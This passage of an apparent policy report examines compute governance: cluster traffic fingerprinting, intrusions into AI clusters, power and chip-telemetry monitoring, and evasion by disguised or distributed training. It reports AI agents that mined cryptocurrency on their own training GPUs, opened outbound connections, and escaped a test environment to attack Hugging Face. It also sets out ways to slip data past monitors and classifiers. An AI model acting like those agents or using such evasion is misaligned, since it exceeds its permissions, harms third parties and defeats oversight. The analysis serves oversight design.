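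Choosing the right limit would also be hard. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026) notes that experiments on tens of thousands of GPUs are prohibitively expensive and that small experiments do not always predict how a large system will behave, so it uses recorded workloads to model the effects of bandwidth and delay. The bottleneck can also move as a job grows or enters a new phase.

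Network speed has already appeared in law. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, required cloud companies to report clusters that exceeded both a minimum computing power and a network speed of 100 gigabits per second. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, lists bandwidth limits as one way to allow inference while preventing large training runs. These limits depend on inspectors knowing where the chips are, so *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers them for chips that governments have already gathered into monitored facilities.

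### Fingerprinting a cluster's traffic

Another proposal leaves the connections at full speed but makes a record of everything that crosses the cluster's boundary. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, want an operator to be able to prove to an inspector that it has not run undeclared work. Their method relies on hashes, short codes that a computer calculates from data. The same data always gives the same hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The method has four steps:

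1. A gateway decrypts traffic entering the data centre, which then passes through a special device. Outgoing traffic takes the same route in reverse.
2. The device overwrites parts of each message that could hide information, such as arbitrary connection numbers, and releases messages on a fixed schedule so that their timing cannot carry a signal.
3. The device calculates a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the inspector. The operator keeps the full data.
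4. Later, the inspector selects some of the hashes. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that the results produce the same hashes.

If the operator had secretly used the chips for something else and sent out the results, it would have to pass them off as declared work, and the repeated computation would not match. The inspector needs to check only a sample. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one in *k* random checks is

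1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

With 3,200 checks, the inspector has a 96% chance of catching an operator that falsifies one record in a thousand.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Optical splitters divide the light in a cable so that both sides can observe the same signals. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines them. The operator also needs protection from the inspector, who could guess a very short message by hashing every likely possibility. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message or calculating each hash over many messages.

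Storage would be fairly cheap. The operator of a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second at 200 bytes per token, would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre, and more efficient packaging would reduce this cost. Releasing messages on a schedule would delay them by roughly 10 to 100 milliseconds.

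Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device. They tested a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second, whereas the cluster in their example would send about 320 gigabits per second, roughly 8,000 times as much. Other companies and researchers have built individual components that work at 100 gigabits per second or more, so speed is probably not the main obstacle.

An operator could also hide information in a model's answers, which is harder to prevent. Repeating a computation on AI chips can give slightly different results, so the inspector has to tolerate small differences. The operator can use these differences to encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token would escape detection. In a cluster of 200,000 fully used GPUs, this would add up to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three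 days. Making the chips' results exactly repeatable would largely solve this, and some developers already run their models this way.

The method also assumes that no traffic can bypass the device. Inspectors would have to search the building for hidden cables and radio transmitters, and watch for signals sent through the power lines. Even then, an undeclared computation could run. The device would only make its results hard to get out of the building, which would do little against a project whose valuable result was a single short answer.

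## Intrusions: how unauthorised use is found and ended

Intruders can use an operator's chips without its approval, even if the operator follows every rule. Sastry and colleagues treat this as a minor problem, writing that hackers "can easily be expelled once their intrusion is detected". This leaves open how long detection takes and what the operator must do to be sure the intruder has gone.

### Four kinds of unauthorised use

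Premise 4 mentions only hackers, but other people can use chips without permission too.

| Who is using the chips | What the provider or employer agreed to | What may reveal the use | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **An outsider with stolen credentials** | Nothing, though the login is valid | Logins from unusual places, unexpected charges | Cancelling the credentials and removing whatever the intruder left behind |
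| **Someone who opened an account by fraud** | Access for a person or company that does not exist or is not the real user | False documents, unpaid bills, links to closed accounts | Closing the account and watching for the next one |
| **A customer breaking its terms** | Access for other work | Outside reports, or usage that does not fit the stated project | A warning, suspension or termination |
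| **An employee or AI agent doing unapproved work** | Access, but not this use of it | Odd network traffic, job records | Stopping the job and reducing its permissions |

Only the first is clearly an intrusion. In the other three, someone with authority granted the access, so the login system has nothing to flag. When the state-backed Chinese centre accessed Claude 3 through an overseas Amazon account, for example, the login system would have recorded an ordinary session. Identity checks at sign-up can stop some fraud, but they do little about an honest customer whose work later changes.

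### From the first alert to a working system

Suppose a thief steals an engineer's password at the start-up that rents 256 H100s, and starts running jobs on 64 of them.

The first alert may come from the provider's software, which flags a login from a country where the start-up has no staff, or from an engineer whose jobs will not start. Someone then has to rule out innocent explanations, such as an employee travelling or a colleague's jobs already using the chips. The start-up knows who should be working on what, and the provider holds many of the login and network records, so they often need each other's help to confirm an intrusion.

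Containment stops the damage before anyone has found the cause. The start-up disables the login, and the provider can isolate the affected servers from the network. Shutting the servers down is quicker, but it erases their memory, which may hold the best evidence of what the thief did.

Next, investigators look for anything the thief left behind, such as extra accounts or hidden programs. The work depends on how much access the thief gained. A thief with an ordinary login can do only what the engineer could do, but one who gained administrator rights over the machines could have changed the logs, so staff can no longer trust the machines' own records.

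To recover, the start-up reinstalls its software from clean copies, issues new passwords and restarts its training run from the last save. It also has to close the route the thief used, for example by requiring a second device at login. The provider's billing records can help here, and Heim and colleagues list tracing the people behind an incident as a benefit of record keeping.

### The supercomputer break-ins of May 2020

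In May 2020, attackers targeted at least a dozen supercomputers in Germany, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Spain, according to SiliconANGLE's *Supercomputers in Europe hacked to run cryptocurrency mining software* (2020). These were scientific machines, not AI clusters, but they too served many remote users. Researchers often had accounts at several centres, and some had not protected their login keys with a password. The security company Duo reported that this probably helped the attackers move between centres.

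*An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) gives an hour-by-hour timeline of the University of Bath's response, which Davenport led. Bath's machine, Balena, had about 3,000 processor cores and 400 users. It came under attack on 3 May, but the staff learned of the problem only from other centres. An email warning with a weak subject line reached Balena's administrator at 11:23 p.m. on 11 May, and the team started work on it the next afternoon.

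The team soon found that one of the affected accounts could log in to Balena. At 6:07 p.m. on 12 May, Davenport approved a block on outgoing connections. There was still no sign that the attackers had administrator rights. At 2:40 p.m. on 13 May, the administrator concluded that the attackers had compromised the machine, and the university's security manager agreed. Balena was offline by 3:27 p.m., 47 minutes later. Bath had taken ten days to discover the intrusion.

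Recovery took another nine days. Everyone who had used Balena during the attack had to change their university password. Davenport decided against a reset for all 25,000 university users, with online exams due to start on 18 May. By 20 May the team still did not know how the attackers had gained control, so nobody could be sure that a newer version of the operating system would keep them out. The team updated the existing version instead and reopened Balena on 22 May. Six years later, according to Davenport, the flaw was still not publicly known.

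Larger centres had similar trouble. The University of Edinburgh took ARCHER, the national supercomputer, offline on 11 May and reopened it on 21 May with new passwords and keys for every user. Its staff had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre and the manufacturer, and the reopening depended on the results of diagnostic scans, SecurityWeek reported. Several German machines were still offline then, with no restart date. Isambard, a regional British machine, also went offline, although its staff found no evidence of an intrusion. Part of it was still unavailable on 26 May, according to HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020).

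The attackers' aim is uncertain. The security team of EGI, a European federation of research computing centres, found hijacked machines mining the cryptocurrency Monero and relaying other traffic, according to SecurityWeek. Mining earns digital currency by performing calculations, so it turns stolen computing time into money. Duo noted that some of the centres found no sign of mining, and Davenport suspects the mining was camouflage.

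### Amazon's mining campaign of 2025

Commercial clouds have more automatic monitoring than a university, but their attackers work faster. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a mining campaign that began on 2 November 2025. The attackers used valid credentials with wide permissions rather than exploiting a flaw in Amazon's services. Their mining programs were running within ten minutes of the first login.

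The attackers first checked how many machines each account could rent. In the attack that AWS describes, they then set up 14 groups of servers, some with GPUs. Each group was meant to start with 20 machines and could grow to 999, which would have totalled 280 machines at first and almost 14,000 at most. But the customer's quota set the limit, and the attackers used all of it. Quotas that providers impose for ordinary commercial reasons therefore also limit how much compute an intruder can use.

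Amazon's GuardDuty service, which looks for threats in customers' accounts, detected logins from unusual networks and places, commands the accounts did not normally use, and connections to known mining sites. Amazon's engineers then noticed the same techniques in several customers' accounts and recognised them as part of a single campaign.

Amazon alerted the customers but left them to clean up, because its terms make customers responsible for their own credentials. The attackers had made this harder by turning on a setting that protects servers from accidental deletion, so victims had to turn it off before they could delete the servers. The attackers had also created a new login, so changing only the stolen password would not have kept them out. Amazon does not report how much computing time the attackers took or how long the victims needed to recover.

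### Stolen access for resale

Thieves can also sell the access they steal. In LLMjacking, they steal credentials for large language models and leave the owner to pay for the requests. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) reports that this has cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that charges in some cases passed $100,000 in a single day.

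The most expensive case in *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026) involved an attacker who made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. Google's researchers linked that attacker to a service selling unlimited use of models for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a legitimate plan. Unit 42, the security research team of Palo Alto Networks, has handled cases in which a reseller began using exposed credentials within minutes of their theft.

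Some buyers of stolen model access are people a developer has deliberately excluded. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* found sellers supplying customers whom AI services had banned, as well as organisations in sanctioned countries. Stolen access can cost less than legitimate access, whereas smuggled chips sell at a premium. But the buyer gets only answers from a finished model and cannot use the chips behind it for anything else.

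Expelling one of these users may achieve little. Some sellers promise a free replacement account if the AI company closes the first one, according to 龙's article *黑客盯上AI“金矿*, which is based on an interview with John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group.

Other intruders take over the machines themselves. Hultquist says that criminals and state-backed groups have broken into companies' cloud servers to run their own AI models there. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) reports that hackers linked to China have done this. A company that has just installed AI systems expects its computing use to jump, so it may not suspect the extra load. Because the intruders run their own model, no outside AI company can monitor what they ask it to do.

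### Unapproved work by AI agents

The unauthorised user can also be a program that the operator started. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by Alibaba researchers, reports that during the training of ROME, an AI agent that writes and runs code, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers. These included attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

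The researchers first suspected a faulty network setting or an outside attacker, but the violations kept returning at irregular intervals in several training runs. They compared the times of the firewall's alerts with the training records and found that the alerts coincided with the agent running code. The agent had diverted GPUs from its own training to mining cryptocurrency, and in one instance it had opened a connection to an outside machine that could have let someone bypass the firewall. Nobody had asked it to mine or to leave its test environment.

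The paper does not give the number of GPUs, the dates, or how long the team took to find the cause, but it does show why this kind of misuse is hard to recognise. The job had permission to use those GPUs, which would have been busy anyway, so the team discovered the agent's behaviour through its network traffic. Stopping one run was not enough because the behaviour came back in others. The researchers then added examples of safe conduct to the agent's training data.

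A more serious case followed in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and used exposed credentials to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) called the attack the first significant hack by autonomous AI. The agents were looking for ways to solve their test tasks, and they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July and connected it to the break-in a day later.

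Hugging Face, the victim, knew about the attack before OpenAI did. It announced on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it, and OpenAI then asked whether the attack had affected OpenAI, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). On 20 July, OpenAI asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) argues that OpenAI missed warning signs despite evidence of suspicious behaviour.

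Hugging Face also replaced other passwords and keys as a precaution, tightened the rules for what could run on its clusters, and hired outside investigators. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a serious alert now reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI's Control Room can now halt a job's output within 35 seconds, but in July the company took about eight days to notice a job that needed halting.

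### How long intruders stay

It is fairly typical for an intrusion to go undetected for eight to ten days. Among the break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, investigated, the median time from intrusion to detection rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*).

The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs at the victims' companies. These workers are the closest thing to insiders in the figures, and security staff have little reason to investigate someone who logs in every day with a company account.

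In 52% of the investigations, the victim found the first evidence itself, up from 43% in 2024. The other victims, like Bath, heard from someone else. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so a victim that discovers a spy on day 122 may have lost all record of how the spy got in. Kutscher recommends keeping logs for much longer.

These figures cover all kinds of computer systems, and most of the intruders wanted data or a ransom. Someone running jobs on thousands of AI chips would be easier to notice than someone copying files. But the figures leave out undetected intrusions.

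### What a late discovery costs

If an intruder occupies *n* chips for *t* hours and a chip-hour is worth *p*, the holder loses computing time worth

*n* × *t* × *p*.

Suppose an intruder takes 64 of a provider's 1,000 H100s, at the October 2026 price of $2.74 per chip-hour:

| Time before the intruder is stopped | Chip-hours taken | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 11 | $29 |
| 8 hours | 512 | $1,400 |
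| 10 days, as at Bath | 15,360 | $42,000 |
| 14 days, the overall median | 21,504 | $59,000 |
| 122 days, the median for espionage | 187,392 | $513,000 |

The provider loses the full value only if it could have rented out those chips. If the chips would otherwise have been idle, it loses what it spends on electricity, about ten cents per chip-hour, or $2,200 over 14 days.

The clean-up can cost more than the theft. If the intruder gained administrator rights and the provider had to close the whole cluster for nine days, as Bath did, the provider would lose 216,000 chip-hours. Those are worth about $592,000, ten times the value of what the intruder took in 14 days. Such a loss gives the provider a strong reason to reopen before it has finished investigating.

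A thief can run up a bill much faster through a model's paid interface than by renting chips. At $2.74 per chip-hour, a thief would have to rent about 46,000 H100s at once to reach $1 million in eight hours, and few quotas would allow that.

The amount of computing stolen matters more than the money when the aim is to keep AI chips from a particular group. At 40% of their peak speed, 64 H100s would take 45 days to perform 10<sup>23</sup> operations, the threshold for biological models in the 2023 American executive order, which has since been revoked. An intruder could train a small specialised model on that much stolen computing time. Reaching the order's general threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 24,000 chips for 122 days, and a provider would almost certainly notice the loss of that many.

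### How much "easily" covers

Premise 4 is right that the holder of a chip can always end an intruder's use of it, by cutting the power if necessary. When the intruder has only a customer's login, ending the session can take only minutes, and the rest of the cluster can keep working.

An intruder who has gained administrator rights is much harder to expel without interrupting service to everyone else. The holder must then either shut down the whole system or run machines it does not fully trust. In either case, the phrase "once their intrusion is detected" leaves out the time needed for detection, which is the slowest part. Detection took ten days at Bath and about eight at OpenAI, and it typically takes four months in espionage cases.

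Operators also have to keep expelled intruders out. An intruder who kept a second login, or can buy another stolen one, can be back the same day. Bath reopened Balena without knowing which flaw had given the attackers control, so its staff could not be certain the attackers were shut out.

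## Monitoring energy and compute use

Many intrusions go unnoticed for days or months, so how easily an operator can expel an intruder depends heavily on premise 5, that monitoring energy and compute use can detect one. The same monitoring could also help a provider check what an authorised customer is doing, but this is harder. An operator looking for an intruder knows which chips should be busy, so any extra work is suspicious. But a customer that has paid for a thousand chips may keep them all busy, so the provider has to work out what the chips are being used for.

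### What meters and counters show

Computation uses electricity, so an Nvidia H100 that typically draws about 70 watts when idle can draw up to its rated 700 watts under heavy load. Counters built into the chip also report how busy it is, how much memory is in use, its temperature and clock speeds, and how much data it exchanges with the rest of the server. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) found that reading these counters once a second does not measurably slow the chip.

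Measurements become less specific further from the chip:

| Where | What someone can measure | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip** | Activity, memory use, power and data traffic | A busy chip that should be idle, and often the type of work | Who started the job |
| **Rack** | Power drawn by all its servers | A group of chips that starts working unexpectedly | Which chip is responsible |
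| **Building** | Total power and internet traffic | One very large training run | A small job among many |
| **Electricity grid** | Power supplied to the site, often hour by hour | A large data centre that nobody has declared | What the chips are computing |

A rack of Nvidia's recent Vera Rubin chips draws 190 to 230 kilowatts, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). From hour to hour, a site that trains large models has steady demand, like some factories, because thousands of chips run near full power for days or months. Ansari adds that infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. But observers can't tell from heat or total power whether the chips are training a model or simulating the climate.

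### Sixty-four hijacked chips

Suppose an intruder starts running jobs on 64 idle H100s, and each chip draws about 600 watts more than when idle. If the chips fill two racks, total power rises by about 38 kilowatts, or 19 kilowatts per rack. A rack of 32 H100s draws about 41 kilowatts when fully busy, so the increase is obvious on the rack's meter.

The same 38 kilowatts is 0.04% of the power of a 100-megawatt site. If ordinary changes in demand move the site's load by 1%, that is one megawatt, or 26 times what the intruder uses. Someone watching only the building's main meter would not notice the intruder's use.

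Even at the rack, an operator can interpret a high power reading only by comparing it with the list of scheduled jobs. A chip that draws 700 watts with no job assigned to it needs an explanation. This comparison can expose an intruder who has bypassed the scheduling software, for example by installing a hidden program that mines cryptocurrency.

Comparing power readings with the scheduler's job list does not expose an intruder who has stolen a customer's password. The scheduler lists the intruder's job under the customer's name, so the readings match the list, and only the customer can tell that none of its staff started the job. Power readings also don't help much when the chips would have been busy anyway, as when Alibaba's AI agent diverted GPUs from its own training to cryptocurrency mining. An intruder with administrator rights may also be able to falsify the chip's counters, because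 software reports them, but a separate meter on the rack avoids this.

In the cases at Bath, Amazon and Alibaba, the first signs were outside warnings, unusual logins and suspicious traffic, not power readings. Premise 5 holds for a hidden job on idle chips, as long as the operator measures power at the rack level or below and keeps an accurate list of jobs. Records of logins and network traffic are more useful against someone with a valid login.

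### Compute accounting

To check an authorised customer, a provider can start with how much computing the customer has done. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. If a customer uses *n* chips for *t* seconds, each chip has a peak rate of *R* operations per second, and the chips achieve a fraction *u* of that peak, the total is

*C* = *R* × *u* × *t* × *n*.

The fraction *u* is called utilisation. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. For 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation for 30 days, or 2.592 million seconds, the total is

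(9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × 0.4 × (2.592 × 10<sup>6</sup>) × 1,000 ≈ 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

This is a tenth of the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce those risks and to report serious incidents.

The provider knows *n* and *t* from its billing records and *R* from the chip's specifications. It can assume a value for *u* or measure it with the chips' counters, but sometimes it does not need to know *u*. Even at their full 8-bit speed, which is twice the 16-bit speed, the 1,000 chips would perform only about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 30 days. The provider can therefore be sure, without inspecting anything, that the customer has not passed the European threshold on those chips in that month.

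A high compute total is harder to interpret, because the same 10<sup>24</sup> operations could come from one training run, ten smaller ones, or a month of answering users' questions.

A regulator may also want to check the cloud provider's figures. Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors examine how much capacity a provider has supplied to its customers. They rate this new type of audit as moderately effective and relatively invasive.

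Measuring electricity use provides a check that does not rely on the provider's records. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on hidden computation from a record of power use. The limit can be loose, because power does not rise in proportion to the number of operations. Small errors also matter at a large site. If an inspector can account for all but 1% of a 100-megawatt site's power, the unexplained megawatt could run about 1,400 H100s, ignoring cooling and other equipment. At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in three weeks and 10<sup>25</sup> in seven months.

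### Telling training from other work

Accounting measures the amount of computation but not its type. Workload classification is used to try to identify the type from physical differences between workloads. When a model answers a question, the chip runs the input through the model once, in a forward pass. In training, the chip also runs a backward pass to calculate how each weight should change, then updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a text takes about three times as much energy as a forward pass over the same text.

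The simplest way for a provider to classify a workload is from the customer's order alone. A customer that rents tens of thousands of chips on a fast network probably plans a large training run. The provider can then ask the customer what the job is and check the answer against its own measurements.

To distinguish types of work more finely, researchers use a classifier, a program that learns to recognise them from labelled examples. Heim and colleagues describe earlier classifiers that were 95% accurate on AI jobs with ten different model designs, but they warn that a 5% error rate may be too high for reports to a regulator. Suppose 10 of a provider's 10,000 jobs are forbidden training runs. A classifier that is right 95% of the time for both kinds of job would flag nine or ten of the forbidden jobs, along with about 500 innocent ones. A provider therefore has reason to question a flagged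 customer, but the flag alone is a poor reason to cut off the customer's access.

Rahman and Tajdari tested a newer classifier on nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. They recorded 1,404 runs, of which 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 included 36 cryptocurrency mining runs, as well as graphics, scientific simulations and idle chips. The classifier used nine readings a second from the chips' own counters. It distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, and it mistook about 3% of the other work for training.

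When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight types of GPU and tested it on the ninth, it was still more than 99% accurate on undisguised jobs, so a provider might not need a new classifier for every generation of chip. But the largest machines in the experiment had eight GPUs, far fewer than the thousands in a large training cluster.

### Training in disguise

A customer that expects monitoring can disguise its job. Rahman and Tajdari tested this over five rounds, inventing disguises and then retraining the classifier to recognise them. Some disguises mixed training with inference, some imitated mining, and others kept the chip less busy than usual. Several evaded the original classifier almost completely. Once the classifier was retrained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time.

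Disguises the classifier has not seen are a better test, because a real evader would not supply examples in advance. The researchers grouped the disguises into 20 families and tested the classifier on each family after training it on the others. It detected at least 90% of the disguised training in 15 of the 20 families.

The classifier did worst when the evader knew how it worked. In the last round, one disguise ran a copy of the classifier alongside the training job and paused training whenever the copy rated the job too suspicious. Such tricks evaded the previous round's classifier up to 94% of the time. A new classifier, retrained on some of them, detected between 43% and 87% of the others. A provider that relies on a classifier therefore has to keep the classifier's details secret and update it regularly.

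These results also assume that the readings are genuine. A cloud provider can usually ensure this because it controls the system that manages its customers' machines, but an outside inspector checking the provider cannot, because the provider could send false readings or replay old ones.

An inspector could instead measure the current flowing into the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, using 930 five-second recordings that covered 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads.

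Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training in four ways, testing the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. The fourth combined inference with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The classifier detected this 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a check for the brief dip in power when the chip updates the weights raised the detection rate to at least 98%.

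A monitor can also be built from recordings of permitted work alone. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the supply current of an H200 while it was idle or serving a model, and built a monitor that flags anything different. In recordings from a separate day, the monitor detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

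That rate is low for one chip, but if each of 1,000 chips in a data centre had its own monitor with the same error rate, staff would receive about 114 false alarms an hour. They would have to combine signals from many chips or ignore brief alarms, which would make short episodes of training easier to hide.

The monitor also depends on reference recordings that contain only permitted work. Kimpson used 340 five-second samples of permitted work to set the alarm's threshold. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training to these, the monitor raised no alarm for any of the training in one test where training and inference shared a chip. An inspector can reduce this risk by supervising the recordings and testing the monitor on known training, although a test with ordinary training would not have revealed this failure.

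### The rhythm of a large training run

Probes on every chip would be expensive, so an inspector might prefer to measure the whole building's power use. Large training runs have a recognisable pattern of power use. Thousands of chips calculate together, then use less power while they exchange results, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Inference is less synchronised because users' requests arrive at different times. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes a study in which training servers left only about 3% of their power supply spare at peak, compared with about 21% for inference servers.

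In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested a method that tracks this rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, so an ordinary hourly electricity meter would be too slow.

An operator can make the rhythm less regular by changing the amount of work in each cycle. The most extreme version hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale experiments, the operator also needed 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model.

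These results come from a simulated data centre, and real ones may be harder to monitor. A large enough battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm completely, and other equipment with a similar cycle could cause false alarms. In the simulations, one training run accounted for 90% of the power used for computing. The method is therefore suited to finding a huge training run in a building that is supposed to do only inference, and it would not find 64 hijacked chips.

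### When hiding is worth the cost

Monitoring can discourage evasion even if it doesn't detect every case. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so an evader has to rent more chips or wait longer. At $2.74 per chip-hour, renting 1,000 H100s for 30 days costs about $2 million. Disguising the run would raise the cost of the same amount of training to between $2.7 million and $6.4 million.

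A customer also has to consider what happens if the provider catches it. Suppose a secretly trained model is worth *V* to the customer, the disguised run costs *D*, the fine is *F*, and the probability of detection is *p*. If detection means losing the model, evasion pays only when

(1 − *p*) × *V* − *p* × *F* > *D*.

If a run costs $3 million and has an 80% chance of being detected and fined $10 million, the model has to be worth more than $55 million to justify the run. That might deter a start-up, but probably not a government that considers the model vital to its security.

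In June 2025, the American research organisation RAND studied cloud monitoring using game theory, which analyses choices where each side has to anticipate the other, as providers and evasive customers do. Ansari reports two points from the study. First, AI work is unusually easy to recognise by its share of multiply-accumulate operations, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Second, identity checks do not need a compute threshold, because they rely on who the user is and what the user intends. A provider can therefore identify a customer it should refuse even if that customer never rents many chips.

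### Training spread over many sites

An evader can also stay below a threshold by splitting a training run among many small groups of chips. Methods such as DiLoCo make this possible because each group trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally exchanges results with the others.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimated how far an evader could get this way. The test case was a draft treaty that would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Rahman assumed that the evader buys its own chips, keeps every site below that limit, connects the sites at 100 megabits per second, and trains for no more than about two years. The estimated cost of the hardware rises steeply with the size of the run:

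| Training compute | Sites | Cost of hardware | Compute for an equally good model at one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10<sup>24</sup> FLOP** | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| **10<sup>25</sup> FLOP** | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| **10<sup>26</sup> FLOP** | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |

The last column accounts for the limited memory at each site, which forces the evader to train a smaller model for longer than is efficient. At 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the evader spends $3.8 billion on a model that a well-designed central run could match with about a fifth of the compute. Distributed training is therefore a much greater threat to the European threshold than to a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

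Measuring each building's power use would not help much, because sixteen H100s draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as three home electric-car chargers. Internet traffic is a poor guide too. Rahman calculates that a site could take part in a 10<sup>25</sup>-FLOP run with less than 40 megabits per second of traffic, and could vary the timing to avoid a recognisable pattern.

The estimates for the biggest runs are uncertain. The largest published run using these methods, Covenant-72B, took 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about a two-hundredth of 10<sup>26</sup>. Rahman had to extrapolate from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model to runs with thousands, and also assumes that the evader has enough good training data. But the conclusion that someone could pass 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP with two small sites requires much less extrapolation.

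Rahman recommends measures that do not depend on noticing one big cluster. A register of chips with location checks would be highly effective against companies and moderately effective against states, though it would miss older chips that cannot report where they are. Rewards for whistleblowers would also work well against companies, because every site needs people to install and maintain the equipment, but less well against states. Rahman also suggests short-notice inspections, as well as financial investigations to find suspicious purchases.

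Rahman proposes limiting memory as well as speed. Fifty older A100 chips are about as fast as 16 H100s but have more than three times as much memory, so they can hold a larger model without exceeding the treaty's limit. Rahman would require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This would raise the cost of a secret 10<sup>25</sup>-FLOP run by roughly half. Rahman rejects caps on internet speed because they would burden everyone else, and doesn't expect monitoring internet traffic to help much.

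An evader could try the same method by renting 16 chips from each of 34 providers. The customer would use about 284,000 chip-hours at each provider over two years, half as many as a start-up that rents 256 chips for 90 days. A classifier might detect that the customer was training something, but small training jobs are common and legal. As with other split purchases, the providers would discover the larger project only by pooling their records.

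### The privacy objection

Monitoring that catches more evaders usually reveals more about honest customers too. A company's computing records can show when it is preparing a new model and how much it is spending. Its code and data may contain trade secrets or people's medical records. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) examines how far the US government could make providers report such information without violating the Constitution.

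The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable government searches, but courts have generally not extended this protection to information that people voluntarily give to a company. In 1979 the Supreme Court applied this principle to the telephone numbers a person dials, as distinct from what the person says on the call. Lu argues that chip-hours and usage logs resemble the numbers dialled, so the government could probably require providers to report them. Lu expects encrypted training data, which is more like the conversation, to remain protected, though courts have not settled the question.

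The Fourth Amendment does not restrict a provider that looks for abuse for its own business reasons. But if a law forces the provider to search customers' files, a court may treat the provider as an agent of the government.

The First Amendment limits what the government can make companies say. Lu thinks the government can still require providers to report plain facts, such as the date and size of a training run. A rule that requires them to judge whether a model could help malicious hackers is more doubtful, because that judgment is partly a matter of opinion. The draft American rule of January 2024 would have required reports on models with such capabilities without explaining how to identify them.

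Lu's strongest objection is to forcing providers to write software that breaks their own encryption. Some American courts have treated computer code as speech, so Lu argues such an order would probably be unconstitutional. The question came up in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to write software to unlock a gunman's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, and the court never fully resolved the issue.

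Heim and colleagues reply that a useful system can work without customers' code or data. Billing records already show which chips a customer rented, how they were connected and for how long, and are hard for the customer to falsify. These records are enough to calculate an upper limit on the customer's compute and to identify the few customers that could be training a very large model. Lu also favours limiting reports to such objective data, but warns that the system becomes less useful as regulators receive less information.

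To detect disguised training, however, a provider also needs readings from the chips or their power supply. Rahman and Tajdari consider the chips' counters compatible with privacy because the counters do not give access to a model's weights, training data or code.

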